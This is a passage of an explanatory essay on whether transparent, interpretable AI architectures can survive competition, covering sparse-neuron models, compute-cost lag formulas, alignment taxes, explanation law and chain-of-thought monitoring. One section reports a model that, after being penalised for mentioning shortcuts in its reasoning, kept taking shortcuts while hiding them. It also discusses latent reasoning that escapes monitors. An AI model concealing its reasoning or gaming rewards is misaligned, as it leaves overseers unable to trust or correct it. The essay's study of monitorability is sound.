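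In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible meaning for 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The change alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50% smaller. Rescaling each layer's output removed this penalty, but it also enlarges features that the function had just shrunk, so some superposition may survive where people looking at the neurons don't notice it. This remaining superposition, which the design was supposed to remove, may partly explain why performance recovered.

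Korznikov and colleagues used a stricter limit of eight active neurons out of 8,192 in each layer. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction error and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further sentences, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced the model's prediction almost completely. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

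The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one to predict equally well. That overhead is moderate compared with OpenAI's, especially since most of the neurons are inactive at any moment. But the model has only five layers and was trained on very simple stories, so nobody knows whether the overhead would stay moderate for harder text.

Mixtures of specialised experts already save computing power, but ordinary experts are large and no easier to read than other networks. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrank each expert to one neuron and removed the non-linear function that neurons usually apply. A router selects a few neurons from a very large pool, and the layer's output is

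Σ gᵢ aᵢ (bᵢ · z),

where z is the input, gᵢ is the router's weight for neuron i, bᵢ is what the neuron reads and aᵢ is what it writes. Once the router has chosen, the layer only multiplies and adds, so one can calculate each neuron's contribution exactly.

Given the same amount of computation, these models predicted text about as well as the best alternatives, or better, in sizes up to 4 billion parameters, although they had to store many more parameters. The evidence for readability is weaker. It comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories, which used similar sets of neurons for words with similar roles, such as the names of different characters. This shows that the neurons are organised, but not what they compute or why the router selected them.

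Much like Steerling-8B, Backpack models make only this last step readable. They add up vectors for the senses of words, but an ordinary network still decides how much weight each sense gets.

The easiest option is to leave the design alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary language models are as sparse when described with the models' own neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to untangle a model's activations. A short list of neurons may still be hard to understand if each has several meanings, but the result suggests that ordinary networks are less tangled than people who argue for redesigning them usually assume.

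## Would competition defeat transparent architectures again?

Transparent architectures would probably lose again among the most capable models if they kept needing as much computing power as they do now. They could survive in areas where people have a particular reason to want them, and a design that needed much less computing power might compete more widely. Their prospects depend largely on whether more data and computing power can close the gap. HOG detectors had almost stopped improving, so no realistic amount of either would have brought them level with R-CNN. Language models with readable circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones, but if that multiple stayed constant, they could still match any given ordinary model years later.

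### A ceiling or a delay

A language model's error usually falls as the computing power C for its training grows, roughly as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α),

where L∞ is a floor that the error approaches but never reaches, and A and α are constants. Suppose a transparent design has a floor of 2.0 and an ordinary one has a floor of 1.8. Once the ordinary model's error falls to 2.0, no budget will let the transparent model keep up. Its floor on error acts as a ceiling on its capability.

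A cost multiple works differently. The transparent model can reach any error that the ordinary one can, but it needs k times as much computing power. If the computing power of the largest training runs grows g-fold each year, the transparent model has to wait until growth has supplied the extra factor of k. That takes t years, where gᵗ = k, so

t = ln k / ln g.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that training compute for the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms and data also let developers get more from the same compute. Researchers multiply this software gain by the growth in training compute to estimate the growth in "effective compute". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the software gain, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least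 understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Effective compute might therefore be growing 15-fold or even 50-fold a year.

| Cost multiple k | Lag at g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 15 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
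| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

With fivefold growth and a multiple of 100, a developer at the end of 2026 could offer a transparent model about as good as the best ordinary models of early 2024. Few customers would choose it for difficult work. With a multiple of 2, the developer would be about five months behind, which many customers might not notice.

The two right-hand columns assume that transparent models benefit from every improvement in software. Such models would benefit from better training data, which may account for much of the recent progress. But they might gain nothing from techniques that suit only ordinary architectures, in which case the gap would widen.

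Growth in training compute could also slow. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, an architecture that needed 100 times as much compute would lag by five years. The gap in capability at any one moment would be no wider, but reaching a given level of capability would take longer.

A company could pay the multiple instead of waiting. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. If all its models cost twice as much to train and run, the quarter's bill would be nearly $20 billion. If they cost 100 times as much, it would be nearly $1 trillion.

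### When the multiple grows

A multiple that rises with scale is worse than a constant one because the delay keeps getting longer. This happens if the transparent model's error falls more slowly as computing power increases. Let α₁ be the exponent for the ordinary design and α₂ the smaller exponent for the transparent one, and ignore the floors. Setting the two errors equal gives

k(C) = B · C^(α₁/α₂ − 1),

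where B is a constant. If α₁ is 1.2 times α₂, each year of progress in ordinary models takes the transparent design 1.2 years to match, so it falls another 2.4 months behind every year.

Something like this happened to the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main design for language models before the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate that the multiple rises to about 77 at the larger training budgets typical of 2017, and that at 2023 budgets it is 352 even compared with an early transformer. If the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year, these multiples correspond to lags of 1.3, 2.1, 2.7 and 3.6 years.

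The 2023 figure is extrapolated to about 10²² arithmetic operations from LSTM experiments that each used fewer than 10¹⁷. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. But the rise from 7.9 to 29 occurred within the experiments.

So a design can look only slightly inefficient in a small experiment but fall far behind at full scale. This matters for Steerling-8B, whose developers claim that concepts add a small, fixed overhead. Madsen and colleagues also estimated the error floors of their models. For models that predict the next token, the floor was 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. Taken literally, this would mean that the ordinary design has the lower performance ceiling. More likely, the oversized concept library in the smallest models distorted this fit too, so the estimates can't rule out a performance ceiling for models with concepts.

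Neglect can also partly explain a high multiple. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas finding good settings for transformers took many people years of work. More careful tuning of LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Transparent designs have had even less attention, so their present multiples could probably be lowered. A fair test would tune both designs equally and measure k at several scales. If k stayed at 3 across a thousandfold range of computing power, for example, the outlook for transparent models would be much better than it seems today.

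### Three alignment taxes

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of making a system behave as people intend. The interpretability tax is a similar idea, and it is part of the alignment tax when people make a model readable for safety. Jan Leike, writing when he led safety research at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds, which *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* quotes at length:

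- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned model.
- A development tax is the extra effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one that is sufficiently aligned.

Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing power a model needs, when in use, to recover its lost performance. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers for 10% of tasks and one for the rest, it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30%. (Leike wrote 40%, and a reader corrected him.)

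The lag formula converts a performance tax on training into a delay, which can be added to the time-to-deployment tax. At fivefold annual growth, a multiple of 2 means a delay of five months. If labelling the data for concepts held up the release by another six months, the model would be 11 months late. A development tax may be easier to bear because much of the work is reusable. For example, Guide Labs built a library of 33,700 concepts that it can reuse for larger models.

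Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost only 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. He also noted that alignment training sometimes improved benchmark scores, which makes the performance tax negative. But this training modified an existing, ordinary model, whereas a company has to choose a transparent architecture before the most expensive stage of training and must start again if the model disappoints.

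A loss in performance matters less when a model doesn't have to compete for customers. Leike made this argument about AI systems that do alignment research inside a company. It might also apply to a transparent model that checks the work of a stronger, opaque one. Stronger models generally make better checkers, but a checker can be somewhat weaker than the model it checks, so a transparent model that lagged by a year might still be useful.

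### Buyers, rivals and substitutes

The pessimistic case is that buyers have too little reason to pay for transparency. A customer who asks an AI agent to repair a program benefits immediately if the repair works. Being able to read how the agent decided is mostly useful when something goes wrong, and often to somebody else, such as a regulator or a person harmed by the decision. Academic benchmarks that scored only accuracy similarly gave researchers too little reason to work on transparency.

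There is little direct evidence of what buyers would pay for a readable language model. Steerling-8B is the obvious product to study, but it was less capable than most of the models its developers compared it with. If it sold poorly, the reason could be either that customers didn't care about readability or that they wanted a more capable model.

A company that adopted a transparent design alone could also fall behind its rivals. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had equal computing power and only Anthropic adopted a design with a multiple of 2. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If both rates continued and each dollar bought the same computing power at both companies, Anthropic would need ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years to catch up, even with an unusually large advantage in growth and a fairly small multiple. If both companies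 adopted the design, neither would lose ground to the other, but each could gain by switching back. Only a law or an enforceable agreement covering every serious competitor would remove that incentive.

Post-hoc interpretation also offers buyers a cheaper alternative to transparent models. A transparent model has to compete with the best ordinary model plus whatever tools exist for explaining it. Those tools need not slow training, and researchers can keep improving them after the model's release. In the medical test of Steerling-8B, correcting an ordinary model with a post-hoc method worked better than correcting Steerling through its built-in concepts.

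Madsen and colleagues object that post-hoc tools explain models that weren't trained to make those explanations valid. A tool may show that a model's activations contain certain information without showing that the model uses it. This is a good scientific objection, but it affects sales only if buyers can tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Buyers could change what they demand after an expensive accident that a plausible explanation had helped to conceal.

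### Where simple models are just as good

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tabular data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income.

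One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to assess the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It can use more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues trained a program to find a short list of rules instead. The list predicts an arrest within two years only if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida, although neither was very accurate.

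Rudin also has a general argument for why such models should exist. Many different models may fit a dataset almost equally well. If L* is the lowest error that any model achieves, the set of models that are nearly as good is

R = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε },

where f is a model and ε is a small tolerance. When this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. The argument doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem, and finding it can take a lot of computation.

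The people who design a table of data have already chosen meaningful inputs, whereas the hardest part of PASCAL was getting from pixels to such inputs. Rudin's evidence from tabular data is therefore of little use for judging general language models or vision systems. She also helped develop ProtoPNet to make image classifiers readable, but it usually reduced their accuracy somewhat.

Her COMPAS example also shows that a readable model can lose for reasons other than accuracy. A company can sell access to a secret formula but would struggle to charge for three short rules.

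In medicine, researchers have deliberately chosen a less accurate model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. On one dataset, a neural network assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The researchers still considered the network too dangerous to use on patients.

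They had found out why from a different model, which learned readable rules from the same data. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but a system that used it to send them home could have killed them. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody knew what else it had picked up. In 2015 Caruana's group used a modern additive model, whose curves doctors can inspect and edit. It was slightly more accurate than an opaque random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees.

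Doctors also still use scores that they can add up by hand. The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score estimates the risk of stroke in people with a common type of irregular heartbeat. A 76-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure scores four points, two for his age and one for each condition. But medicine also accepts opaque models. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, where the input is an image and deep networks have a large advantage.

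### What the law asks for

Lenders have kept readable scoring systems partly because they must explain their decisions. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. A traditional scorecard makes this easy, because the lender can see which answers lost the most points. But the lender does not have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant, so it can use an opaque model and extract the main reasons afterwards.

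European law is more demanding, but it doesn't require a readable model either. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a customer in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula would not sufficiently explain the decision. It suggested that a company could instead tell people how different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find that out by rerunning an opaque model with altered inputs.

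The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain important decisions, and requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027 or later. Even when fully in force, the Act would not require any particular architecture.

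These laws create a market for explanations in which transparent models compete with post-hoc tools. Transparent models have an advantage where they are as accurate as the alternatives, as they often are in assessing loan applications. A rule that required proof of an explanation's faithfulness would help them much more, because faithfulness is harder to prove for post-hoc explanations.

### Written reasoning as a test case

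Recent language models offer a test of whether developers will protect a readable design when a more efficient one might exist. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language (a chain of thought) before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to monitor this text for signs of misconduct. A model could instead reason entirely through its internal activations (latent reasoning). This might be more efficient because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

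Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have publicly supported keeping models' reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which they co-wrote, calls the ability to monitor that reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. An agreement among rivals is valuable because it makes each less afraid of falling behind the others, but this recommendation came from individual researchers and does not bind their employers.

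*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that a training run accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy gives up a training signal to keep the reasoning informative, though the accident suggests that the signal would have been of little use.

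OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way requires more computing power and slightly reduces capability, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each size of model only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain. They wrote that accepting it may become necessary as models take on more important work, but this does not mean that OpenAI already does so.

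The trend since then has been less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models reason without writing down the steps, and that some other kinds of training give models more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, some faster than the institute expected.

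There are also signs that at least one developer might give up some readability. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, repeats a news report that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the company and was relying on the outlet's reporting, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI decided to do. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and they disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant.

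This case bears directly on architecture, because the choice between written and latent reasoning is partly a design choice. So far developers have had to give up little for readability, because they adopted written reasoning to make models more capable and it was also readable. R-CNN's developers faced the opposite situation, since the readable part-based design was less accurate. The real test will come when a developer has a latent-reasoning model that clearly outperforms its written-reasoning models and must decide whether to release it. If several companies held such models back for a year or more, that would be strong evidence that readability can survive competition.

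Written reasoning is also less transparent than a readable circuit because it can leave out what mattered most, as Google's accident showed. Preserving it would show that developers are willing to protect a useful source of information, but not that they would rebuild their models so people can follow the computation itself.

### A release withheld

A company will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

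We can learn little about architecture from this, because OpenAI objected to the model's behaviour, not to how hard its workings were to read. The delay was also short. At fivefold annual growth, waiting one month is equivalent to a multiple of 5^(1/12) ≈ 1.14, and waiting two months to a multiple of 1.31. A company that accepts such a delay has not shown that it would accept a multiple of 10, let alone 100.

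Alignment tests could still help transparent designs indirectly. If strict tests delay opaque models, a design that passes them sooner reaches the market earlier. Saving four months of safety work would offset a multiple of 5^(1/3) ≈ 1.7. Nobody has yet shown that transparent models pass such tests faster, but a developer could check by timing the same safety review on matched transparent and ordinary models.
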